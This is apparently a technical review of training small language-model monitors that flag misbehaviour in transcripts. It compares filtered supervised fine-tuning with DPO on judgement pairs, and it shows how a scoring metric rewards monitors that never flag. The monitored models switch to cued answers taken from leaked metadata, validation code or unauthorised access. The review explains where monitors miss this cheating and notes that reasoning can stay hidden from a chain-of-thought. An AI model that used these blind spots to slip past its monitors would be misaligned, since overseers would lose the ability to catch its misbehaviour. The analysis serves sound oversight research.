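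A result from Nayakanti and colleagues may reflect this. They used a small model and a larger one to write reports, and looked at 994 cases in which both were wrong at first. With eight further attempts, the small model produced a correct verdict in 52.0% of these cases, against 13.2% for the larger one. The experiment doesn't show whether the small model found better reasons on later attempts or its guesses just varied more.

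Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and keeping the pair only if the judge is right both times. A judge that guesses at random passes this check a quarter of the time instead of half. A monitor reads a single transcript, so there is no order to reverse, but a developer could relabel the options in a multiple-choice question and require the same verdict again.

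Even a judge that isn't guessing can reach the correct verdict by poor reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026) describes two judges that preferred the same story. One gave mostly generic praise, such as saying the plot was better, and matched 8.3% of the reasons on a human checklist, while the other matched them all. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers, but its rationale accepted the second answer's mistaken conversion as correct. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep all three judgements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when one judge, gpt-oss, had opening statements from both sides of a debate, it took shortcuts instead of working through the problem, even where its verdict was correct.

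Checking that the rationale agrees with the verdict doesn't solve this, because a judge's rationale usually supports its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators who read rationales for incorrect verdicts could infer the incorrect verdict from 87% of them and the correct one from only 2%. A useful check has to compare the rationale with the transcript.

*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of legal reasoning, uses such a check after matching quotations against the statute. A judge from a different model family works through the statute before reading an answer's conclusion, and it must name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. A checker for monitor reports would examine the transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict. The check requires an extra model call for each report, and GRACE applies it only to a sample. *Judging the Justification*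 instead ranks rationales that share the same verdict, so that training can favour the sounder ones.

Human reviewers aren't a complete safeguard either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on explanations of moral judgements. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they found errors in the reasoning. They also noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. A reviewer who agrees with a monitor's verdict could therefore miss that its rationale leaves out the decisive step.

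### Hard cases and class balance

The filter also changes which transcripts appear in the training data. In the contract experiment, the first attempts by the two models gave a correct verdict for 86.2% of the 7,191 training cases. Further attempts, up to 32 for the small model, raised this to 96.5%. The filter removed the remaining 253 cases because no attempt produced the correct verdict, and 153 of them concerned three of the 17 statements.

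On these three statements, the model trained on filtered reports was right in 66.1% of test cases, compared with 87.0% for the model trained on the bare verdicts for every case. On the other 14 statements, the gap was much smaller (82.6% against 90.1%). This suggests that losing hard cases lowered accuracy somewhat, although it doesn't explain the whole gap.

A developer can keep a hard transcript in the training set by telling a stronger model the correct label and asking it to write a report that justifies it. Islam and colleagues object that this teaches reasoning in support of a decision already made. ImageRSI instead adds or repeats cases similar to those the current judge scores poorly on. If no model can produce a sound report, a person could write one, or the developer could train on the verdict alone.

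The balance of the training data also matters. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements for each of the two possible verdicts, so that the judge couldn't improve by favouring one side. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which trains models to predict a judge's scores for their own answers, reports that mid-range scores dominate an ordinary sample and leave the model poor at predicting extreme ones. For a monitor, balancing flagged and unflagged transcripts serves the same purpose, and also corrects for a quotation check that rejects more flagged transcripts than unflagged ones.

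However, balancing the training data changes the threshold the monitor needs. Suppose half the training transcripts show misbehaviour, and the monitor gives a new transcript a 0.9 probability of misbehaviour. If its probabilities are accurate for the training mix, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one transcript in a thousand shows misbehaviour, the odds fall to 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Developers who balance the data should therefore reset the threshold on realistic traffic.

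Averaging the loss over each report's tokens can also unbalance the two classes. A report that flags nothing is shorter, because it has no categories or quotations. If it has 150 tokens, its verdict has a weight of 1/150 in that report's loss, while the verdict in a 600-token flag has a weight of 1/600. The "no misbehaviour" verdict then gets four times the weight, even when the two classes are equal in number. Summing the loss over tokens, as Lin and colleagues do, gives every verdict the same weight.

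### What passes from teacher to student

When one model trains on another's reports, researchers call the first model the student and the second the teacher. The best-known evidence on what the student learns comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

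The imitator resembled ChatGPT mostly in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model without imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of imitation gives a model little new knowledge.

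But the same paper reports an important exception. Training the model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised its score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Imitation worked for this narrow skill, and monitoring is also fairly narrow. The result is less likely to carry over to monitoring reports, though, because the factual answers were only a few words long, so nearly every token carried the content being tested. Most of the tokens in a report concern form and wording.

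In a more recent experiment, reported in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved arithmetic problems better when it first wrote meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Qwen3-235B, fine-tuned on these outputs, learned to write the filler too. Its accuracy improved, but was no better with the filler than without it, because the useful computation had taken place inside the teacher and wasn't in the text. In MoME, the student likewise learns to write reports that don't include the private reasoning of its teacher, GPT-5-nano.

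Wang and colleagues' results show that student models can gain real competence from filtered judgements, and they don't always need a stronger teacher. Islam and colleagues trained a guardrail on reasoning written by its own base model, and it beat comparable models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in three of four tests. The guardrail also used a different loss, so the source of the reasoning may not be why it did better.

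A small model trained on its own reports has less of another model's style to absorb, but the filter, including its rule for breaking ties, can reintroduce that style. Nayakanti and colleagues scored correct reports by how exactly they quoted the contract. Where the scores differed, the larger model's report scored higher 76.2% of the time. Most cases were ties, however, and a rule that resolved them in favor of the small model's own reports meant that it wrote about 80% of the training data. In a comparison without that rule, the small model wrote 21.5% of the data, and the quotations in the selected reports matched the human annotations slightly better.

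## Preference optimisation on pairs of judgements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on the incorrect reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves out.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a longer procedure. In that procedure, developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that get a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

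Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a reward model. If a model balances the reward against the penalty as well as possible, the reward of any answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice, the remaining difference in reward gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. In a monitor's training data, the labels take the place of people's choices.

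For one judgement pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

As before, x is the transcript and the monitor's instructions, and θ is the model's parameters. The chosen report is y_c and the rejected report is y_r. The monitor in training assigns a whole report the probability p_θ, the product of its token probabilities. The reference, a frozen copy of the model, assigns it the probability p_ref. Each report's log-ratio, log(p_θ / p_ref), is positive if the report has become more likely than under the reference, and negative if it has become less likely.

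The number β comes from the penalty in the older procedure, where a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. The margin is β times the difference between the log-ratios. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has brought the chosen report's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected report's to −3. The chosen report is about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

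### Which pairs count most

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

where m is the margin. Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen report up and the rejected report down. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats the two pushes as separate losses that share a single weight. The part of the weight that varies from pair to pair is σ(−m). It is large for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and small for those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The table gives some invented cases with β at 0.1.

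| Log-ratio of the chosen report | Log-ratio of the rejected report | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| +12 | −18 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −8 | +12 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight can make a language model degenerate. But the weight has a drawback when some labels are wrong, as some of MoME's probably are. If the monitored model makes an honest mistake that is wrongly labelled as one to flag, a monitor that judges the transcript well will rank the pair against the label. The pair then keeps a high weight, so training most strongly corrects the monitor's best judgements. A pair at a margin of −2 counts nearly 19 times as much as one at +3.

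"Wrongly" here is also relative to the reference, because the loss measures each report's log-probability against the reference's. Suppose the reference gives the chosen report a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −180. Training moves them to −198 and −183, so the log-ratios are again +2 and −3. The software counts this pair as correctly ranked, yet the rejected report is still more than three million times as likely as the chosen one. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor would write the correct report.

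### When the chosen report becomes less likely

The third row of the table has the same margin and loss as the second, although the chosen report is only about 1/55 as likely as under the reference. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen texts falls along with the loss. The lost probability goes to other texts, which is harmless if they are as good as the chosen text, but they may have the opposite meaning.

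Razin and colleagues produced both outcomes in very small experiments. They trained models to answer with a single token whether they agreed with a statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they applied DPO to one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

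A short calculation explains how the chosen text can lose. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small training step on one pair, the change in the chosen report's log-probability is proportional to

$$\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

Preference optimisation affects the chosen report's probability in two ways. It raises that probability directly, but pushing down the rejected report also lowers it if the two reports depend on the same features of the model. If the two reports' gradients point in the same direction and the rejected report's is larger, the chosen report becomes less likely.

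Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score of the same form that replaces gradients with the model's internal vector representations of the text, summed over all positions. If S_c and S_r are the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, the score is S_c · S_r − ‖S_c‖², and a high score predicts displacement. On two ordinary preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while simpler similarity measures did not.

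Displacement can also undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on one test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop.

The verdicts in a judgement pair are opposites, like "Yes" and "No", so probability lost at the verdict would likely go to a variant such as capitalised "True". This might break the JSON format but wouldn't reverse the judgement. Pairs that share a verdict and differ only in the quality of the rationale are more like "No" and "Never", and could be riskier.

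Report length may also matter. The sums in the similarity score usually grow with the number of tokens, so other things being equal, the score is higher when the rejected report is longer. Wrong flags will often be longer than the correct passes they are paired with. If so, the pairs meant to teach a monitor to pass innocent transcripts are the most prone to displacement.

### Adding a supervised term

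A common remedy is to add the loss from supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the combined loss, which for a monitor is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \frac{\alpha}{T}\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen report and α sets the strength of the added term. The combined loss is no longer the same for the second and third rows of the table, because the added term is larger when the chosen report is less likely.

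*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the added term on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Under ordinary DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training, especially if the model had already been fine-tuned on them. Supervised training beforehand was therefore no substitute for the term. With the term and several rounds of new pairs, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

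The term is weak on long reports, however, because it divides by their length. For a 600-token report with α at 1, it raises the chosen report's log-probability with a weight of 1/600, or about 0.0017. At a margin of 0.5, DPO's weight is 0.1 × 0.38, or about 0.038, which is about 23 times as strong. The two weights become equal only at a margin of about 4, when DPO is barely updating on the pair. An α copied from work on short texts may therefore have little effect on monitor reports.

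Razin and colleagues also found that removing pairs whose two texts were similar preserved the refusal rate better than adding the supervised term did. A fall in the chosen text's probability isn't always a problem. In *AIPO* (2024), a study of DPO over repeated rounds, a variant of DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected texts while the model's performance improved. A developer who sees both fall should check which other texts have become more likely before changing the loss.

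### What the monitor learns from a pair

The log-probability of a report is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Until two reports on the same transcript diverge, their tokens have identical log-probabilities, which cancel in the margin and the gradient. Both reports in a MoME pair begin with the same bracket and field name. The next token is "true" in one and "false" in the other, so the verdict is the first token that affects the loss.

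Supervised fine-tuning lacks this subtraction. In the mathematics experiment, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* found that fine-tuning a model only on correct solutions also made incorrect solutions more likely, with log-probabilities close to those of the correct ones. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem have a lot in common, and the model learned everything they share. Correct and incorrect reports in a fixed JSON format probably have even more in common.

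DPO also pushes harder than supervised fine-tuning on a verdict that the monitor already gets right. When the probability of the correct verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the push from supervised fine-tuning falls to a fifth of its earlier size. In DPO, the chosen report pushes the correct verdict up and the rejected report pushes the incorrect one down. If there are only two possible verdicts, these pushes add up to the same total at any probability, and the total shrinks only as the margin for the whole pair grows.

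These are good reasons to expect pairs to move the decision boundary more than filtered reports do. But the terms for the two reports cancel only up to the verdict. After that, the reports differ in their categories, quotations, rationale and length, and all of these differences affect the margin. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing the style of the reports without improving the verdict.

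A slight shift towards the style of the chosen reports can lower the loss as much as a large rise in the probability of the correct verdict. Suppose β is 0.1 and the verdict alone has to produce a margin of 0.5. The log odds of the correct verdict must then rise by 5, which takes its probability from 50% to 99.3%. If the verdict's probability doesn't change and the chosen report has 599 other tokens, the monitor reaches the same margin when each of those tokens becomes about 0.8% more likely.

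If the critique came before the verdict, the two reports in a pair would start to differ at the critique's first word, and the verdict would be one of the last differences instead of the first. Such pairs could teach a monitor to reason its way to a verdict, but more of its early training could go into learning the critic's wording.

### Learning the author or the common verdict

The model can learn differences in style as a shortcut when most of the chosen reports share an author or a verdict. Random differences would matter less. In MoME's pairs, author and verdict are probably correlated, because GPT-4o-mini flags much more than GPT-5-nano does.

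Suppose GPT-5-nano wrote the "no misbehaviour" report in every pair, and that verdict was correct in 75% of them. A monitor could ignore the transcripts and favour GPT-5-nano's report every time. With a constant margin of 1.10, it would rank 75% of the pairs correctly and cut its average loss from 0.69 to 0.56. It would flag new transcripts less often, as if someone had raised the threshold, but it would be no better at telling which ones contain misbehaviour.

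With an even split, no fixed preference can lower the average loss. Yang and colleagues don't report the mix of verdicts in their pairs, so readers can only infer whether their monitor took either shortcut. Across their six monitored models, only about 20% to 27% of answers moved to the cued option, which would make "no misbehaviour" the more common correct verdict. But their labelling seems to require the monitor to flag honest mistakes too, which would shift the mix the other way.

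Balancing the verdicts stops the trained model from using the verdict as a shortcut, but it may still be able to use the author. If GPT-4o-mini sometimes passes a transcript that GPT-5-nano flags, the chosen reports could be half flags and half passes and still come mostly from one author. To block both shortcuts, a developer would need equal numbers of chosen reports for each of the four combinations of author and verdict. There may be too few pairs in which GPT-4o-mini passes the transcript and GPT-5-nano flags it to do this.

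In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both texts in a pair, so authorship doesn't reveal which one was chosen. When the texts come from another model that isn't available, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen texts. This brings the reference model closer to the data but doesn't remove differences in authorship between the chosen and rejected texts.

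*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* also examines online DPO, in which the model generates new pairs of texts throughout training and a reward model ranks the two texts in each pair. For a monitor, the transcript's label could replace the reward model. Each pair would then contrast two judgements that the monitor might make at that stage of training. But transcripts on which the monitor is confidently wrong would yield no pairs, because it would never write the correct verdict.

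The developer can test for either shortcut by removing the transcripts from the pairs, training a model on the reports alone, and checking how often it ranks new pairs correctly. If the result is well above 50%, the reports contain clues that let a model rank them without the transcript.

### Reports that differ in too many ways

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did not improve long reports of another kind. QUEST is a family of agents that search the web and write up what they find. For open-ended tasks, a judge model scored the reports against criteria such as coverage, readability and insight. Xie and colleagues paired higher-scoring reports with lower-scoring ones on the same task and trained the agent to prefer the higher-scoring one. Training was often unstable and prone to overfitting.

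They suggest two reasons. Long reports differ in coverage, organisation and use of evidence at once, so it is hard to say which is better overall. A small difference in score also may not reflect a real difference in quality. Both are hypotheses about a preliminary experiment, for which they publish no figures. The scores probably had some value, because reinforcement learning with similar scores did improve the agent's open-ended reports, although its reward also included a citation check.

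Judgement pairs avoid the second difficulty because one verdict matches the label and the other doesn't. The first difficulty remains, since a correct verdict can come with a vague rationale and an incorrect one with careful quotations. In that case, DPO trains the model away from the careful quotations as well as the incorrect verdict.

When DPO is used to train models that write reports on medical images, the usual approach is to pair a doctor's reference report with the model's own, less accurate one. The two reports differ in phrasing and word order as well as in findings, and DPO trains on all of these differences. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DPO-Clin.

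DPO-Clin replaces the reference report with a rewritten one. Software first extracts the medical findings from the reference and the model's report, along with whether each is present or absent. It then matches the findings and lists those that the model invented, missed or described wrongly. GPT-4o uses this list to write the chosen report, which keeps the wording of the model's report but states the facts of the reference. The model's original report is the rejected one, so the two differ mostly in medical content.

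Hu and colleagues tested the effect by putting the doctors' reference reports back into the pairs. Scores for overlap with the reference wording rose slightly, but measures of clinical accuracy fell considerably. The rewriting also had to be accurate. When GPT-4o rewrote reports without the list of findings, DPO made the model worse.

For a monitor, the equivalent would be to rewrite the rejected report with the correct verdict. In the flask example, GPT-5-nano wrongly passes the transcript because "The student applies the gas law and settles on an option." The rewritten report would flag the transcript and state that the student applies the gas law and then settles on the option in the metadata. It would also have to add the category and a quotation, so the two reports could never match completely. If GPT-4o writes every chosen report, any trace of its style would identify the correct one.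 Having GPT-4o paraphrase the rejected reports too would reduce this risk.

DPO-Clin also has a way to stop the model from ignoring its input. It finds a second image for which the rejected report is correct, and trains on the same two reports in reverse order. The loss for the two images is

$$-\log\sigma(m_1) - \log\sigma(-m_2)$$

where m_1 is the margin of the rewritten report over the model's original for the first image, and m_2 is the same margin for the second image. A model that prefers the rewritten report regardless of the image gains on the first term and loses at least as much on the second. Neither authorship nor a common verdict can lower this loss.

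One could build the same kind of set for a monitor from two transcripts. In the first, the flask model writes "But the metadata lists D. I will go with D." In the second, it writes "But the metadata lists D. I will keep C." The monitor should flag the first and pass the second. Both reports would have to quote only words that appear in both transcripts, such as "the metadata lists D". Otherwise the monitor could choose the report whose quotation matches the transcript, without judging what the model did.

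Swapping the images brought a moderate gain. For one model on a large set of chest X-rays, training on the rewritten pairs with the ordinary DPO loss raised an accuracy score averaged over 14 kinds of abnormality from 0.389 to 0.420. Adding the second image raised it to 0.437.

DPO-Clin's results suggest that similar wording in the two reports need not be harmful. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs, but Razin and colleagues also found that token overlap predicted displacement poorly. Their score depends on the model's internal representations, so a developer can calculate it for the rewritten pairs and remove the worst.

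### Good margins and unchanged behaviour

Even with suitable pairs, the figures that DPO software reports during training can be misleading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese chat model refuse harmful requests. The most informative attempt used pairs that the model had written itself, with a refusal as the chosen text and a compliant answer as the rejected one. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of the 16 new harmful requests it was tested on.

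A margin has no upper limit, so the reported margin of 1.03 cannot be perfect, as the paper calls it. With β at 0.1, it means that the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers differed by about 10. The published figures imply a log-ratio of about +8.5 for the chosen refusals and about −1.8 for the rejected answers. The refusals had therefore become almost 5,000 times as likely as before training, so displacement was not the cause.

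Menezes and colleagues attribute this to how the software calculates the margin. It feeds the model each text token by token, so at every position the model sees the correct beginning of the refusal. In use, the model has to begin the refusal itself, and its first token largely decides whether it refuses. If a refusal has 60 tokens, a gain of 8.5 needs only an average increase of about 15% in each token's probability. A first token that starts at 1% might then rise to 1.15%, and the model would still comply almost every time.

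A monitor that gives its verdict first can fail in the same way. Suppose it wrongly flags an innocent transcript by answering "true". DPO could teach it that an accusing rationale is unlikely to follow "true" for this transcript. That would increase the margin, because the rejected report contains such a rationale, but it would not change the verdict, which the monitor writes first. The danger is probably smaller than in the chat model, since an undecided monitor already gives both verdicts a fair probability. It is greatest on transcripts where the monitor is confidently wrong.

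Supervised fine-tuning succeeded where DPO had failed. Menezes and colleagues trained a later version of the model on written refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier mix with too little general data had made the model refuse half of the harmless requests in a smaller test. In this case, supervised training on one side of each choice greatly changed which requests the model refused, and the mix of examples determined the size of the change.

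The comparison isn't controlled, because the attempt with the margin of 1.03 used the first generation of the model and the successful fine-tuning used the second. DPO also failed on the second generation, with about 28,400 preference pairs from other sources, but Menezes and colleagues give no detailed results for that attempt. All of these attempts trained a chat model with a strong tendency to comply, not a monitor.

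A developer who trains a monitor with DPO should have it write complete reports on held-out transcripts periodically during training, and count the misses and false alarms in its verdicts. Tracking the probability of the correct verdict at the position where the verdict appears would show earlier whether the growing margin between preferred and rejected reports comes from the judgement or from the text that follows.

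## One base model trained both ways

To compare the two methods, Yang and colleagues trained one open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, once on filtered reports with supervised fine-tuning and once on judgement pairs with DPO. DPO scored higher, and they concluded that pairs work better, but the same model without any monitor training scored slightly higher than both on average. The score depends on how many transcripts a monitor flags, not on which ones, so it doesn't measure whether either method made the monitor better at choosing which transcripts to flag.

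### The two training runs

Both runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and their shared narrow dimension, here 16, is called the rank. A 2,000 × 2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it needs only 2 × 2,000 × 16, or 64,000, trained values. This makes training possible on modest hardware, and Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

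The other published settings were also the same for both methods: a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16 examples and a single pass through the data. If the published totals include the held-out 20%, supervised fine-tuning updated the model about 300 times and DPO about 370 times.

Yang and colleagues then compared five monitors, all using the MoME prompt. Two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, which had written the training reports. The other three were the Qwen model before monitor training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The test used the same four question sources and eight cues as the training data.

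### The published scores

Yang and colleagues report a Monitor Effectiveness Score (MES) for each combination of cue and question source, which gives 32 scores per monitor. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100. The table shows unweighted averages over the four sources, calculated from the reported scores.

| Cue | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Untrained Qwen | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
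| Professor's opinion | 60.8 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 81.9 |
| Mark beside an option | 55.7 | 76.4 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 85.5 |
| Wrong answer among the examples | 59.2 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Same position in every example | 47.4 | 74.0 | 88.2 | 78.6 | 92.1 |
| Forced wrong start | 44.8 | 73.7 | 90.0 | 80.6 | 89.3 |
| Metadata | 70.6 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| Validation code | 43.1 | 70.3 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 94.7 |
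| Unauthorised access | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 68.6 |
| All 32 scores | 58.2 | 75.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

Yang and colleagues report that the DPO monitor scores highest on six of the eight cues and beats the fine-tuned monitor in most conditions. They take this as a sign that a monitor learns more from correct judgements contrasted with incorrect ones than from correct examples alone.

The results support the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, since DPO scores higher in 25 of the 32 cases. The claim about six cues is true only for the two AIME sources, and only if a tie in each counts as a win. DPO leads on four cues for the graduate-level science questions, two for the moral scenarios, and four when the four sources are averaged.

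DPO scores higher than the untrained model in 16 cases, ties in two and scores lower in 14. Most of its deficit comes from the unauthorised-access cue, where its score on the science questions falls to 52.71. Without that cue, DPO would be slightly ahead, at 85.5 against 84.8. Supervised fine-tuning beats the untrained model only on unauthorised access and scores lower in the other 28 cases.

An unweighted average also gives AIME half the weight, although it has only 60 of the roughly 1,400 questions. Weighting each source by its number of questions gives 85.2 for the untrained model, 82.2 for DPO and 79.1 for supervised fine-tuning. On these scores, both methods made the model worse overall, DPO less so than supervised fine-tuning.

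### What the score rewards

The MES combines the two products that Yang and colleagues use to measure misses and false alarms. Let f be the monitor's flag rate, q the share of answers that moved to the cued option, and k the share that stayed the same. The score is the harmonic mean of a and b:

$$\text{MES} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = 1-(1-f)\,q, \qquad b = 1-f\,k$$

Like the two products, the harmonic mean is the same for all monitors with the same flag rate, whichever transcripts they flag. This is because q and k describe the monitored model, so only f differs between monitors that read the same transcripts. The formula therefore may not penalise a monitor that is good at only one of its two tasks, even though a harmonic mean is low if either part is low.

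The next table applies the formula to 100 invented transcripts, 20 of which moved to the cued answer. The last two columns show alternatives. One keeps the harmonic mean but replaces the products with the actual numbers of misses and false alarms, each divided by 100. The other multiplies the share of bad transcripts the monitor catches by the share of good ones it passes.

| Monitor | Bad transcripts flagged (of 20) | Good transcripts flagged (of 80) | MES | With actual errors | Share caught × share passed |
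|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes a few errors | 18 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Flags only good transcripts | 0 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The monitor that never flags anything gets the highest MES. Counting actual errors raises the perfect monitor's score to 1.00, but the monitor that never flags still scores 0.89, because the misbehaviour it misses makes up only 20% of all transcripts. A sound score has to divide misses by the number of bad transcripts and false alarms by the number of good ones, as the last column does.

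When most answers move to the cue, the formula instead favours flagging everything. If 70 answers move and 30 stay the same, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.82, a perfect one scores 0.79 and one that flags nothing scores 0.46.

Calculus gives the points where the best strategy changes. Yang and colleagues define k as 1 − q, in which case a small increase in the flag rate raises the score only if

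$$q\,b^2 > (1-q)\,a^2$$

For a silent monitor, a is 1 − q and b is 1, so flagging a few transcripts helps only if q exceeds (1 − q)³, which happens when q is above about 0.32. Below that point, any flagging lowers the score, however accurate it is. By the same reasoning, flagging everything is best when q is above about 0.68. Between these two values, it is best to flag some transcripts but not all. At q = 0.5, for instance, a monitor that flags half the transcripts at random scores 0.75, the same as a perfect monitor.

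The MoME data includes cues near both ends of this range. On average, cues moved about 20% to 27% of answers, a share at which staying silent is better under the formula. The unauthorised-access message moved Qwen3-4B's answers on 66.4% of the moral scenarios, close to the point where flagging everything is best.

### Working back to the flag rates

Yang and colleagues don't publish flag rates for the trained monitors. But readers can often narrow down f from the scores, because it is the only part of the score that varies between monitors.

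The clearest case is the validation-code cue on AIME 2025, where DPO scores 97.06, the second-highest value reported. A harmonic mean can be that high only if both parts are at least 0.943, so DPO's false-alarm measure, f × k, was at most 5.7%. GPT-4o-mini's score of 42.83 on the same cue must come from false alarms, which is possible only if the monitored model kept its answer at least 72% of the time. Together, these bounds mean DPO flagged at most about 8% of these transcripts. The same algebra gives a range for each of the other monitors.

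For unauthorised access, the table also assumes that GPT-4o-mini flagged everything and that the monitored model kept 27% of its answers. GPT-4o-mini scores 84.16 on all four sources, which is what a monitor that flags everything would score at that keep rate. Four such different sets of questions are unlikely to have the same keep rate to two decimal places, so Yang and colleagues may have used a single rate for the whole cue.

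| Monitor | Validation code, AIME 2025: score | Implied flag rate | Unauthorised access, science: score | Implied flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.83 | 72–100% | 84.16 | 100% (assumed) |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.68 | 45–64% | 83.68 | 92–95% |
| After SFT | 82.97 | 26–40% | 84.12 | about 99% |
| Untrained Qwen | 85.98 | 21–34% | 81.50 | 74–79% |
| After DPO | 97.06 | 0–8% | 52.71 | 0–12% |

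In both cases, supervised fine-tuning raised the flag rate and DPO lowered it. In the first case, the ranges for the untrained and fine-tuned monitors overlap only because the exact keep rate is unknown. For any given keep rate, the fine-tuned monitor flags about a fifth more than the untrained one.

These figures also put bounds on the monitors' false alarms. On the validation-code cue, at most about 6% of answers can have moved to the cued option. The untrained monitor flagged at least 21% of the transcripts, so it raised false alarms on at least 14% of the transcripts. DPO's false alarms can't have exceeded 8%, so it did reduce them. But a monitor that flagged nothing would have scored at least 96.8 on the same transcripts, so DPO's very high score is no evidence that it could recognise misbehaviour.

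The result for unauthorised access is worse. A score of 52.71 is possible only if at least 64% of the answers moved to the cued option. The DPO-trained monitor flagged at most 12% of the transcripts, so it missed more than four fifths of this misbehaviour. The untrained monitor flagged about three quarters of the transcripts. If the assumption about GPT-4o-mini is right, DPO made the monitor almost unable to detect the cue that most often changed the model's answers.

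The assumption can't be exactly right everywhere. On AIME 2024, three monitors score slightly more than 84.16 on this cue, which the published formula does not allow at these rates. This may be because the formula ignores answers that moved to an option other than the cued one.

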